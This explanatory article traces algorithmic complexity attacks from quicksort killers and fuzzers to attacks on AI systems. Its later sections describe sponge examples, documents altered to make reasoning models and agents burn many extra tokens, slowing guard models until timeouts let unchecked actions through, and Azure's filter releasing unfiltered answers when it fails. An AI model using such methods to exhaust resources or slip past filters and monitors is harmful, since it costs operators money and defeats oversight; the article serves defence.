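An outside attacker can rarely replace a program's comparison routine, but can replace it in a copy of the program, save the list that results, and send that list to the original. *quicksort killer* does this for the sort in Microsoft's .NET. Picking pivots at random protects a program from saved lists, because it will pick different pivots next time, but not from the live routine, which assigns the values after the program has picked the pivot. OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a test program based on McIlroy's, records 8,388,649 comparisons for a random-pivot quicksort on 4,096 items, about as many as comparing every possible pair.

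### Introsort

A defence that works against both already existed. Musser, in *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms*, published it in 1997.

Many programs then used the median of the first, middle and last items as the pivot, which works well on lists that are already sorted. Musser constructed lists on which it works badly. In a 20-item example from Programming Praxis' *A Median-Of-Three Killer Sequence* (2016), the first, middle and last items are 1, 2 and 20, so the pivot is 2 and the first round separates only two items from the rest. The next pivot is 4, and the pattern continues.

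Musser accepted that such lists were probably rare in real use, but suspected they were more common than they would be if data came in random order. A short program can generate one, and real data often comes from short programs.

Musser's method, introsort, begins as an ordinary quicksort and counts how many times it has divided the list to reach each piece. For a list of *N* items, Musser set a limit of twice log₂ *N*, rounded down, on this count. If a piece reaches the limit, introsort finishes it with heapsort, which is usually slower than quicksort but never takes more than a fixed multiple of *N* × log₂ *N* steps.

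A short proof shows that this works for every input. Quicksort does work at most proportional to *N* at each level of division, and there are at most 2 log₂ *N* levels. The pieces left for heapsort do not overlap, so together they contain at most *N* items, and sorting them takes work at most proportional to *N* × log₂ *N*. The total work is therefore also at most proportional to *N* × log₂ *N*. For a million items, quicksort stops after at most 38 levels, or about 38 million comparisons, and heapsort adds a similar number. McIlroy's routine could make the Irix program do 250 billion comparisons on the same number of items.

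This proof holds whatever the attacker knows, even if the list does not exist before the sort begins. It therefore covers McIlroy's routine, and introsort needs no secret like the one that protects SipHash. In OpenBSD's figures for 4,096 items, introsort took 151,580 comparisons and heapsort alone took 48,233. Most of the difference comes from the 24 levels of division before introsort switches to heapsort. On random lists, Musser found that introsort did almost exactly as much work as quicksort.

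### A library that went without it

According to *Generic Algorithms*, a page from Musser's university, RPI, introsort came too late for the first C++ standard, which required sorting to be fast only on average. Silicon Graphics adopted introsort, and it spread from there to the GNU version of C++. The 2011 C++ standard required a limit for the worst case.

The C++ library of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, still had no such limit. A user demonstrated this with McIlroy's method in LLVM's *libc++ std::sort has O(n^2) worst case* (2014). For 6,400 items, LLVM's sort took 5,264,298 comparisons and GNU's took 244,850. The user offered a fix, but a maintainer first wanted speed tests to check that it would not slow down ordinary sorting. LLVM's developers added introsort seven years later. The change, described by Vaish (2021), in *[libc++] Add introsort to avoid O(n^2) behavior*,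 included a speed test on adversarial lists.

Ordinary use had given them little reason to hurry. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022) reports that only one in several thousand sorts at Google reached the heapsort stage, and that the change brought no significant gain in speed. It also notes that a related function, which finds the *n*th smallest item, could still take quadratic time in LLVM's library. Musser's paper had also included a method for that task with a limit on its worst-case running time.

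### Fuzzers that keep the slowest inputs

Most programs have no proof like introsort's, so developers have to test them for slow inputs. A fuzzer runs another program on huge numbers of generated inputs, usually to find crashes. Ordinary fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and randomly change those inputs to make more. Repeating the same loop a million times reaches no new code, so these fuzzers are unlikely to keep an input for doing that.

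In *SlowFuzz*, Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues (2017) changed the fuzzer to keep inputs that increase the number of instructions the target executes. They counted instructions because running time also depends on whatever else the computer is doing. To get the counts, they had to compile the target with extra measuring code, but the fuzzer had no information about how the target worked.

The paper's example is a quicksort that uses the first item as its pivot. The list 8, 5, 3, 7, 9 makes it execute 37 lines of code. Changing the 8 to a 1 raises this to 52, so the fuzzer keeps the new list and changes it further. Eventually it finds a fully sorted list, the worst case for this quicksort.

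| Target | Slowest input found |
|---|---|
| Simple quicksort | 5.1 times slower |
| Apple's and OpenBSD's quicksorts | 3.3 times slower |
| GNU's quicksort | 26% slower |
| NetBSD's quicksort | 9% slower |
| 25 patterns from web firewalls | 8% to 25% slower |
| bzip2 decompression | about 300 times slower |
| PHP's hash table | 20 collisions among 64 keys |

The figures for the sorts and firewall patterns are relative to the fastest input seen, so they are not amplification factors in the sense used here. This matters most for insertion sort, which SlowFuzz slowed by a factor of 41.6. Insertion sort is very fast on a sorted list but takes about half its worst-case number of comparisons on a random one, so an attacker would make it only about two times slower than it is on ordinary data.

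The bzip2 result is more worrying. A compressed file of at most 250 bytes took about 0.2 seconds to unpack, compared with 0.0006 seconds for the inputs from the first hour of the search. The fuzzer had triggered an obsolete feature that bzip2 keeps for compatibility with old files.

SlowFuzz took about 40 hours to find the 20 PHP collisions, starting from an input with eight. Crosby and Wallach, who knew Perl's hash function, had found a far larger set in only half an hour. Hash collisions are hard for a fuzzer to find because two keys that almost collide take no longer to store than two that are far from colliding. The instruction count therefore doesn't rise as the search gets closer to a collision.

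A change that makes a program run faster can also be a step toward an input that makes it run much slower. *PerfFuzz* (Lemieux, Padhye and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a program that counts words using a small hash table. Replacing the space in "brown fox" with an underscore leaves one fewer word, so the program does less work in total. But the new word shares a slot with "dog", and further collisions in that slot would greatly slow the program. SlowFuzz would discard this input because the total fell. PerfFuzz keeps any input that runs a single step of the program, such as the one that handles collisions, more times than any earlier input did.

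Lemieux and colleagues compared PerfFuzz with SlowFuzz on libpng and libjpeg-turbo, which read images; zlib, which unpacks compressed data; and libxml2, which reads structured text. Each run lasted six hours and used files of up to 500 bytes. Averaged over 20 runs, PerfFuzz's slowest inputs made the programs execute between 1.9 and 24.7 times as many steps as SlowFuzz's did, although SlowFuzz tried more inputs.

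On the word counter, PerfFuzz started from an ordinary English sentence. In nearly every run, it produced inputs with a few different words that fell into the same slot, followed by many repetitions of the word at the end of that slot's list. Each repetition made the program search the whole list.

### Working out slow inputs from the code

Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool can flag nested loops, for example, which often make code slow on large inputs. This covers a large program quickly but doesn't show whether any real input makes the flagged code slow. Symbolic execution searches for such an input. It treats the input as an unknown, works out what conditions it must meet to follow each path through the code, and solves for an input that follows the longest path.

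The number of paths can grow very quickly. *ShadowProbe* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such tool on a program for the travelling salesman problem, and the tool could not handle inputs of size 8 within a 72-hour limit. Based on the smaller sizes, it wrongly classified the program's exponential running time as polynomial.

*Badger* (2018) combines two methods, using a fuzzer to produce varied inputs and symbolic execution to find slower ones. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2018) searched for small programs that generate slow inputs, instead of for the inputs themselves. Once such a program works for short inputs, it can produce inputs of any length.

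From 2015, the US defence research agency DARPA funded work on tools to find worst-case inputs for compiled programs, and secrets that programs leak through their use of time or memory, under its Space/Time Analysis for Cybersecurity (STAC) programme.

### What AI models added

The language model in LAPRAD, the DNS tool, produced an attack that was already public. In 2026, researchers reported using AI models to find previously unpublished inputs that make programs run slowly.

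Xie and colleagues looked for operations that appear fast but do a lot of hidden work. In Python, removing the first character of a text means copying all the rest. A loop that empties a 10,000-character text this way, one character at a time, copies about 50 million characters. Their system, ShadowProbe, scans a program's code for functions with such patterns and collects the other code each function needs. A language model then writes several small programs that generate inputs of any chosen size. ShadowProbe runs the function on larger and larger inputs and reports a flaw only if the measured time grows too fast.

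The researchers tested ShadowProbe on 281 functions from Python's email module, 69 of which had flaws. It flagged 49 of the 69, along with 27 functions that were not flawed. When the researchers turned off the timing step and relied on the model's judgement, it found only 5. A fuzzer guided by running time also found 5, even after they had adapted it by hand. The model was much better at suggesting what a slow input might look like than at judging whether the code was slow. Running the model cost about $0.006 per function, or less than $2 in total.

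Xie and colleagues then applied ShadowProbe to the main versions of Python and Java, the languages Zig and Rust, and vLLM. After checking the results by hand, they reported 162 new flaws. Developers have confirmed 84 and fixed 41.

Not all of these flaws are useful to an attacker. One flaw, in Python since 2013, makes the running time grow exponentially with the depth of a chain of class definitions, but someone who can add class definitions to a program can usually run code in it already. Other flaws are in code that reads email headers, which strangers can write.

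Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped find an attack that used up memory instead of processing time. *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* (Luong, Phan and Lam, 2026) describes how Codex read web servers' code and combined two techniques that had been public for about ten years. The attack worked on five major servers in their default configurations. A home computer could make a vulnerable server unreachable within seconds, and could fill 32 GB of memory on two of the five in under 20 seconds.

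The servers already had limits on this kind of data, but some limited only its total size and others did not count every item. As with KeyTrap, an attacker could cause extra work that the existing limits did not measure. Luong and colleagues recommend limiting both size and number. They report that public repairs to two of the servers led them to the same weakness in the other three, which had no patch when the paper came out.

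AI systems have also found many flaws of other kinds in well-tested software. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in projects that fuzzers had tested for millions of CPU hours. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), the security company AISLE reports that its AI system found all 12 flaws that the OpenSSL project announced in its encryption library on 27 January 2026.

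### The price of one search

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK than human experts had. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use.

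The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. It cuts the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended security. HAWK's designers withdrew it, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026).

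The $100,000 does not include the time of the model's supervisor, a theoretical computer scientist who is not an expert in this branch of cryptography. It is also the cost of one successful search, so it does not show what an average attempt costs.

Checking a result can take longer than finding it. The researchers could check the HAWK attack fairly easily by running it. In the same report, Anthropic describes an attack on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES. That attack was far too slow to run in full. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

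### What each search needs to see

| What the searcher can see | Examples | What makes the search harder |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Perl's colliding strings, ShadowProbe, the attack on web servers | A secret random value chosen when the program starts |
| Running time or instruction counts | SlowFuzz, PerfFuzz, the timing of live websites | Noise, or inputs that show no sign of being nearly slow |
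| Only what the program sends out | McIlroy's routine | Few tries, or outputs that reveal little |
| Nothing useful | Random testing, accidents | Rarity |

Chance is enough to find slow inputs when they are common, as they were for Cloudflare's firewall rule, but it is nearly useless for finding quicksort's worst case. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven items, 64 make the quicksort in the example take the full 21 comparisons. For 20 items, about one order in 4.6 trillion requires the maximum number of comparisons.

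Source code gives a searcher the most information, and AI models have made it much easier to use. Keeping the code secret would stop ShadowProbe, but a searcher with a compiled copy of the program may still be able to measure how much work it does. If the program runs only on the defender's servers, the searcher has to rely on response times, which are less precise, and each test uses up requests.

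McIlroy's routine needs no timing because each of quicksort's comparison requests shows which two items are being compared, and this soon reveals the pivot. People who red-team an AI classifier from outside may learn only whether it blocked a request, which is much less information.

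## AI models whose running cost depends on the input

Timing an AI model reveals slow inputs only if its running time varies between inputs. An image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, takes nearly the same time on every picture because it usually crops or scales them to the same size and passes them through the same layers of calculation. A text classifier splits its input into tokens and does nearly the same amount of work on each one. Longer texts take longer, but the operator can count the tokens before the classifier starts, and the only output is a score.

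A model that writes text has to run again for every token it adds. It stops when it produces a special end token or reaches a limit the operator has set. Two questions of the same length can therefore require very different amounts of computation, because one may lead to an answer of five tokens and the other to one of 5,000.

Reasoning models add to the cost before the answer begins. They first write out intermediate steps, called reasoning tokens, which improves their results on hard problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

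*κ* × (*I* + *R* + *O*),

where *I*, *R* and *O* are the numbers of input, reasoning and output tokens and *κ* is the average cost of a token. With 100 input tokens, 1,000 reasoning tokens and 200 output tokens, the total is 1,300. If the reasoning grows to 20,000 tokens, the total is 20,300, about 16 times as much. (The formula is a simplification, because part of the work grows with the square of the length.)

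An operator can reject a long input immediately, and a user will notice a long answer. But a model's reasoning can grow while the input and answer both stay short, and companies often hide that reasoning from users.

Some classifiers also use more computation on some inputs than on others, often because their designers wanted to save time. In an early-exit network, for example, easy inputs skip the later layers. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow down AI models, describes an attack that removed 90% to 100% of this saving. It compares such attacks to hash collisions and slow regular expressions.

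### Sponge examples

The idea goes back to *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). A sponge example is an input that makes a neural network use far more time or energy than ordinary inputs of the same size. The researchers measured time and energy on a graphics card and an ordinary processor, and estimated the energy use of a specialised chip with a simulator. The table gives the graphics card results, relative to ordinary text of the same length.

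| Task | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| Translating English to French | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| Translating English to German (2018 model) | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| Translating English to Russian | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

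Shumailov and colleagues trace the increases mainly to longer outputs and to inputs that split into more tokens. Models store common words whole and break unfamiliar ones into pieces. In one of their examples, a 16-letter word becomes four tokens, but seven with a typo. Random text takes more computation than ordinary sentences for the same reason. The pronoun task shows that the computation a model uses can vary a lot even when it does not write a long answer.

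Sponge examples had little effect on image classifiers, as the classifiers' fixed design would suggest. They raised energy use by only 1% to 3%, and only on the simulated chip, which saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. On a real graphics card, the difference was too small to measure reliably.

Attacks were much more effective when the attacker had access to the target model. Sponge examples made for one translation model increased that model's time and energy use by factors of 26 to 43, while on three other translation models the factors were between 1.6 and 3.3.

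The researchers also tested Microsoft's Azure translation service, where they could measure only response times. An ordinary 50-character text took about 1 millisecond, and the slowest sponge example took 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long. The tests used about 200,000 queries, and the researchers reported their findings to Microsoft.

The factor of 6,000 is far above anything the researchers measured on their own machines, and part of the gap may come from the baseline. Response times fluctuated during the search, and they suspected that Azure was storing earlier translations and returning them almost instantly. If Azure also did this with the ordinary texts, the factor partly reflects the difference between computing a translation and looking one up. But a 6-second delay from 50 characters is serious whatever the baseline.

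As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring how much time or energy the model uses on ordinary inputs before release, then stopping any input that exceeds a set threshold. They pointed out that limiting the number of requests is not enough, because sponge examples increase the time or energy each request takes.

### Reasoning that the user does not see

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to reasoning models in *OVERTHINK*, naming algorithmic complexity attacks as their inspiration. In their scenario, the attacker can be someone other than the user. The user asks an ordinary question, and the application looks up a web page or document that the attacker has altered. The alteration makes the model do a lot of irrelevant reasoning before it answers the question as usual.

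They tested nine models on three sets of questions. SQuAD and FreshQA ask for facts, while MuSR has three kinds of puzzle that take several steps of reasoning. These are the results for OpenAI's o1:

| Questions | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Increase | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 100%, 100% |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91%, 95% |
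| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10× | 34%, 30% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× | 74%, 72% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× | 56%, 64% |

The attack added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens in each of the five rows, so the extra cost per question was about the same. The factor of 46 is so large mainly because o1 normally needs very little reasoning for SQuAD.

Across the nine models, the increase ranged from 13 to 46 times on SQuAD, 3 to 13 times on FreshQA and 1 to 12 times on MuSR. Accuracy changed by ten percentage points or less, except that Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries, a drop of seven questions out of 50. The answers rarely contained any trace of the added material, so users would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

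Newer models were no more resistant. On FreshQA, GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini. Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

Kumar and colleagues tested several defences on MuSR. Three products that look for malicious instructions (Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard) flagged nothing, probably because the added text didn't break any content rules.

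The paper next tests a filter, in which a language model removes everything irrelevant from the document. When the attacker had tailored the alteration to one document, the filter brought reasoning back below its normal length. But it also removed information that the model needed, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). When the attacker used a general-purpose alteration that fits any document, reasoning stayed at about six times its normal length despite the filter, and none of the answers were correct.

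Rewording the document worked better. Reasoning fell to 0.5 times its normal length under the general-purpose attack and 1.5 times under the tailored one, with accuracy of 50% and 40% respectively. These accuracy figures are probably unreliable, because the table lists the undefended model at 60% accuracy without an attack and 100% with one.

The researchers also suggest using only the user's question to decide how much reasoning to allow, before the model processes any outside text. They did not test this.

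### Agents and the largest increases of 2026

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search or a company's database. Each step is a new request to the model, so an attack can add steps as well as tokens. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) raised the cost of a query to an agent by a factor of up to 658, the largest cost increase for a language model in Gu and colleagues' survey. Some runs used more than 60,000 tokens. The agents still completed their tasks, so checking their results would not have revealed the attack.

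*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, November 2026) reported up to 93.88 times as many requests, again with the original task done correctly. In one case, an agent that normally made five tool calls made 200, the maximum allowed, in all three attempts. It had finished the job but kept checking whether it could stop. Yu and colleagues selected the tasks, so these figures do not represent agents in general.

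The same caution applies to other maximum figures. In *SkillBloat* (2026), an attack on a coding agent multiplied the cost of one task by about 26, from $0.21 to $5.41, but multiplied the cost of the whole set of tasks by only about 3.5, from $133.34 to $464.31.

Attacks that lengthen a single answer have had smaller effects than the largest attacks on agents. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) made answers to mathematics problems up to 26.1 times longer, and inputs found with a small model also worked on large commercial models. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) made answers up to 31.5 times longer, and in extreme cases their own test service ran out of capacity and failed.

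Many of these factors depend on the operator's settings. Gu and colleagues point out that if an attack keeps a model running until it reaches a limit, the factor is roughly the limit divided by the normal length. The agent that went from five tool calls to 200 had a factor of 40, but a limit of 50 calls would have reduced it to 10.

### Token budgets

A token budget limits how many tokens a model can produce for one request. The software counts the tokens as they are produced and stops the model at the limit. This works on every input, whether or not it is recognisable as an attack. Detection is much less reliable. Liu and colleagues' prompts got past a combined check of inputs and outputs 98.4% of the time.

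Liu and colleagues also simulated a server on which 10% of requests were hostile, using four budgets. The last column is calculated from the share of computing time. If a hostile request takes *r* times as much computing time as an ordinary one, hostile requests take up 0.1*r* / (0.1*r* + 0.9) of the total.

| Token budget | Computing time used by hostile requests | Drop in ordinary requests served | Cost of a hostile request relative to an ordinary one |
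|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 28.5% | 3.4× |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 34.1% | 6.8× |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 44.7% | 12× |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 49.8% | 16× |

A small token budget clearly helps, but the simulation underestimates how many ordinary requests it would disrupt. The ordinary requests in the simulation were short factual questions, which need few tokens. On one model, such questions took an average of 1,394 tokens, competition mathematics problems 12,662, and hostile prompts 19,698. A budget of 8,000 would probably cut off many of the mathematics answers. A budget of 16,000 would cut off fewer, but the average hostile prompt could still use about 80% of the tokens it used before.

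Introsort also stops quicksort at a limit, but it then switches to heapsort, which finishes the sort correctly. No equivalent fallback guarantees a correct answer to an open-ended question. When the token budget runs out, the software can return an error, return unfinished text, or make the model answer from the reasoning it has so far.

Stopping a model's reasoning early does not always make its answer worse. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) cites evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes a way to find the shortest piece of reasoning that gives the highest accuracy, by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and having the model answer from each one. This works only after the model has finished reasoning, whereas an operator has to choose a budget beforehand.

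A budget also has to limit the work itself. This is straightforward for a model that writes text, because every output token requires another run of the model. An object detector, which finds things such as cars and people in an image, is harder to limit because it proposes many overlapping outlines and compares them to remove duplicates. Gu and colleagues describe a common setting that limits how many objects the detector reports. The software applies this limit after the comparisons, so it does not necessarily reduce the time they take. The early KeyTrap repairs had a similar gap, because they counted only failed signature checks.

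### Training models to reason briefly

Developers can also train a model to use fewer reasoning tokens. Gu and colleagues cite CoT-Valve, which shortened the reasoning on a set of school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225 and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2%. In another study, telling a model to be concise cut the length of its answers by about 48%, with almost no loss of accuracy outside mathematics.

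These methods save money on ordinary traffic, but neither caps the cost of a request. An attacker may be able to remove or override an instruction to be brief, and training a model to be brief may not work on inputs chosen to defeat that training. If attacked requests still run to the limit, shorter ordinary answers raise the amplification factor, although the total cost falls.

### Who pays and who waits

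Many chatbot providers charge a flat monthly fee, so they pay for any extra tokens. If a provider charges by use instead, attackers have to pay for the costly requests they send. But if an attacker alters a document that someone else's application looks up, the victim pays for the extra reasoning this causes, often without being able to see it. At the price Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, $270 per million output tokens, 7,000 extra tokens would add about $1.90 to the cost of a question.

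A spending limit caps the loss over a day or a month, but an attacker who uses up the limit can cut off the service for everyone who depends on that account. Limits on individual accounts are also weak against an attacker who has many accounts. Gu and colleagues add that an attacker can stay within the limit for each step of a system and still overload the whole system, so operators need to track the total across steps as well.

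Separate queues can keep requests that need a lot of computation from delaying other requests. One system in the survey estimates how many tokens each request will need and sends the request to machines set up for that length. GateDrain, an attack on a cascade for classifying images, shows how a shared queue can delay other users. In the cascade, a small device classified the images it was confident about and sent the rest to a larger model in the cloud. The attack raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, which roughly doubled the cloud's work. In a simulation of a cloud service near capacity, the attack increased the delay for the slowest 1% of other users' requests about tenfold.

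Queues also have drawbacks. Machines reserved for short requests may sit idle while long requests wait, and people with hard but legitimate questions may wait behind an attacker's requests. Sorting requests also depends on estimating their length correctly, which is difficult when an attacker chooses inputs to defeat the estimate.

Limits and queues do not give a system enough capacity to handle a large attack. Gu and colleagues describe a test on a chain of AI models that already had a limited queue and a filter for uncertain results. When the system was attacked, its operators could either let it slow from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs a second or discard 96.7% of the data to keep up.

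## Content filters that cannot finish in time

When a content filter is overloaded, its operator has to decide what to do with the answers the filter hasn't checked. Microsoft has said publicly that Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which companies use OpenAI's models in their own products, sends the answer anyway if the filter can't finish in time.

### Azure's unfiltered answers

Azure runs both the user's prompt and the model's answer through classifiers. The main ones look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. If a prompt reaches the severity the customer has chosen to block, the request fails with an error. If an answer reaches it, the service withholds the answer or cuts it off, and the response gives the filter as the reason.

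Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a different outcome. If the filter is "down or otherwise unable to complete the operation in time", the request "still completes without content filtering". The response has the normal success status code and the same finish reason as any completed answer. The only sign that filtering failed is an error message in the `content_filter_results` field.

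This behaviour dates back to at least October 2024, when Microsoft's *Content filtering* described it in nearly the same words, and Microsoft had not changed it by November 2025. The older pages, however, call the field `content_filter_result`, without the final *s*, so a programmer who worked from an old copy may have written code that looks for the error in the wrong place.

Azure's filter fails open, but a customer can make the finished product fail closed. The answer goes to the customer's application first, and the application can check for the error and hold back anything unfiltered. Microsoft lists this check among its best practices, but each customer has to write it. Tests on ordinary traffic would probably not reveal that it is missing, because the error appears only when the filter fails.

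Microsoft's page gives neither the time limit nor the frequency of such failures. They seem to happen, since ItsBhatti (2025) offered advice on Microsoft's user forum for cases where the filter returns this error every time, but we can't tell from one forum post how common they are.

Even when an answer goes unfiltered, the model may refuse a harmful request, and Microsoft separately monitors the service for abuse. But if an attacker has already got past the model's refusals, the filter may be the last check before the answer arrives.

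### Showing text before the filter has checked it

Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, which is called streaming. A filter needs more than a word or two to judge, so in Azure's default mode the service collects a chunk of text, checks it and then releases it. Users see the answer arrive in bursts. *Azure OpenAI Slow To Stream*, a help page from Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, points people who complain about this to Azure's other mode, the asynchronous filter.

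In asynchronous mode, the service sends every token immediately and runs the filter at the same time. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the stream, but by then the user has received some of the forbidden text. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees that the signal will come within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the violation. In one of its examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song. The flagged passage runs from character 65 to character 1,056, so almost 1,000 characters had gone out before the stream stopped.

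Microsoft recommends that applications remove text that the filter flags late from the screen. This works if a reader has only glanced at the text, but not if the user has saved it as it arrived or another program has already acted on it. Microsoft suggests the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal programming tools and writing assistants. It also warns that its promise to protect customers against copyright claims might not cover text flagged late.

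Microsoft at first offered asynchronous filtering only to approved customers, but now any customer can turn it on. Like the startup snapshots in Node.js, it improves speed by giving up part of a protection, although Azure's customers can read about the tradeoff before they choose.

Bedrock, the service for running AI models from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has the same two modes. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk as soon as it is ready and blocks only the chunks that come after a violation, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. This mode cannot mask sensitive information, presumably because the text has already been sent.

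While the filter is working, asynchronous filtering releases only a limited amount of forbidden text. When the filter is down or too slow, Azure can release the whole answer.

### How other systems handle an unfinished check

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (June 2026) introduced a service that checks an agent's individual steps. The service returns scores, and the customer's program decides whether to block the step, let it through, try again or record it. The program also needs a rule for when no score comes back.

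That could happen under heavy use. AWS's *Quotas* gives a default limit of 1,500 checks a minute for each account in each region, and the service may refuse a sudden burst even below that limit. An agent can take dozens of steps per request. With 30 steps and one check per step, the limit allows 50 requests a minute. The attacks described earlier that make agents take many extra steps could reach the limit much faster. AWS advises customers to spread out their traffic and to wait longer after each refusal before retrying.

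MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, offers a gateway that sends text to Amazon's filter. The gateway waits five seconds by default, and customers can set the limit from one to 30 seconds. A separate setting, "Fail Open", determines whether the gateway lets text through or blocks it if the filter doesn't respond, so companies using the same filter can handle its failure differently.

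Mend's *Error handling*, the manual for a library of AI checks, describes a default in which a check that cannot run does not stop the request. Mend calls this mode "fail-safe", but in the terms used here it fails open.

Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Code, its coding agent, which can run shell commands that change or delete almost anything on a computer. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, instead of the user, reviews the riskier actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code denies an action if the second model gives no verdict. One error message that Anthropic lists reads "could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety".

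| System | When the check cannot finish | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Azure's content filter | Sends the answer unfiltered | Error message inside a normal response |
| Amazon's check for agent steps | Customer's program decides | Error code |
| Gateway for Amazon's filter, default setting | Rejects the request | Error code |
| Gateway for Amazon's filter, "Fail Open" setting | Lets the request through unchecked | – |
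| Mend's library, default setting | Lets the request continue | Flag in the result |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Denies the action | Error message |

Inputs can also be too long to check. A long session in Claude Code may be longer than the classifier can read at once. According to Anthropic, when this happens during a check on a network connection, Claude Code refuses the connection and checks again once the conversation has changed or the software has shortened it. An attacker therefore can't get an unchecked connection just by making the conversation longer.

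### Chat, payments and shell commands

The choice between failing open and failing closed depends partly on who is likely to cause the failure. Let *p* be the share of harmful requests among those that the filter could not check. Let *H* be the average harm from letting one of these through, and *B* the average cost of blocking a harmless request. Per unchecked request, failing open costs *p* × *H* on average, and failing closed costs (1 − *p*) × *B*. Failing open is better when

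*H*/*B* < (1 − *p*)/*p*.

When a filter breaks down by accident, the unchecked requests are the usual mix of harmless and harmful ones. If one in 10,000 is harmful, failing open is better unless a harmful request does at least 9,999 times as much damage as a wrongly blocked one. Attackers who can make the filter time out will do so with their own requests, which raises *p*. When half of the unchecked requests are harmful, failing open is better only if letting a harmful one through does less damage than blocking a harmless one, which is rarely true. An operator who bases the policy on past accidents would therefore underestimate the danger of failing open.

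For a general chatbot, *H* is often small because the model refuses most harmful requests itself, and a rude or unpleasant answer does limited damage. But an outage affects every user, so Azure's default is defensible in such a product, provided that attackers cannot easily trigger the timeout. The default is much harder to defend where a single answer could help someone cause mass casualties. In that case, the filter should fail closed, since most of the people it blocks lose only an answer or some time.

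Payments are easier to hold back, because most customers can wait a minute for a payment to go through, while money sent to a thief may never come back. But blocking every payment the filter hasn't finished checking gives attackers a way to stop sales. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked guard models that reason before giving a verdict and made them up to 148 times slower. A time limit then either let unchecked actions through, including a test purchase, or blocked legitimate ones.

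Shell commands can do lasting damage too, for example by deleting files or sending passwords to a stranger. Blocking a command usually does little harm, because the agent can try another approach or ask the user. It can do more harm partway through a series of commands that only works as a whole. If an agent has deleted the old copy of a database and the check then blocks it from installing the new one, failing closed leaves the system broken. It would be safer to check the whole series before the first command runs, or to make sure the agent can undo each step.

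### Between passing and blocking

A token budget limits how much computation a reasoning guard can use, but the system still needs a way to decide when the budget runs out. A simple text classifier with a predictable running time could take over, much as heapsort takes over from quicksort in introsort, though the classifier will probably make more mistakes than the guard.

Claude Code applies fixed rules before it calls the classifier. It allows most file reading and most edits in the project folder without a classifier check, and it always blocks actions on the user's list of forbidden actions. Anthropic recommends this list to users who want a firm guarantee. The classifier also respects a ban that the user states in conversation, but the ban can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation.

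The *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* for Drupal, a widely used system for building websites, limits how much text it holds. When a sensitive passage begins, the filter stores the incoming text until the passage ends. If it stores more than 8,192 bytes before the passage ends, it stops waiting, evaluates what it has and shows a replacement message. The user may lose some harmless text, but a very long passage can't use up the server's memory or get through the filter just by being long.

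Delaying the answer works for checks that are slow but will eventually finish. Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, has a mode that checks a request while the model works on the answer, and holds the answer until the check is done. If the check finishes first, the user hardly notices it. But held answers take up space, and an attacker can keep adding to the queue until it is full, so the operator still needs a rule for what happens then.

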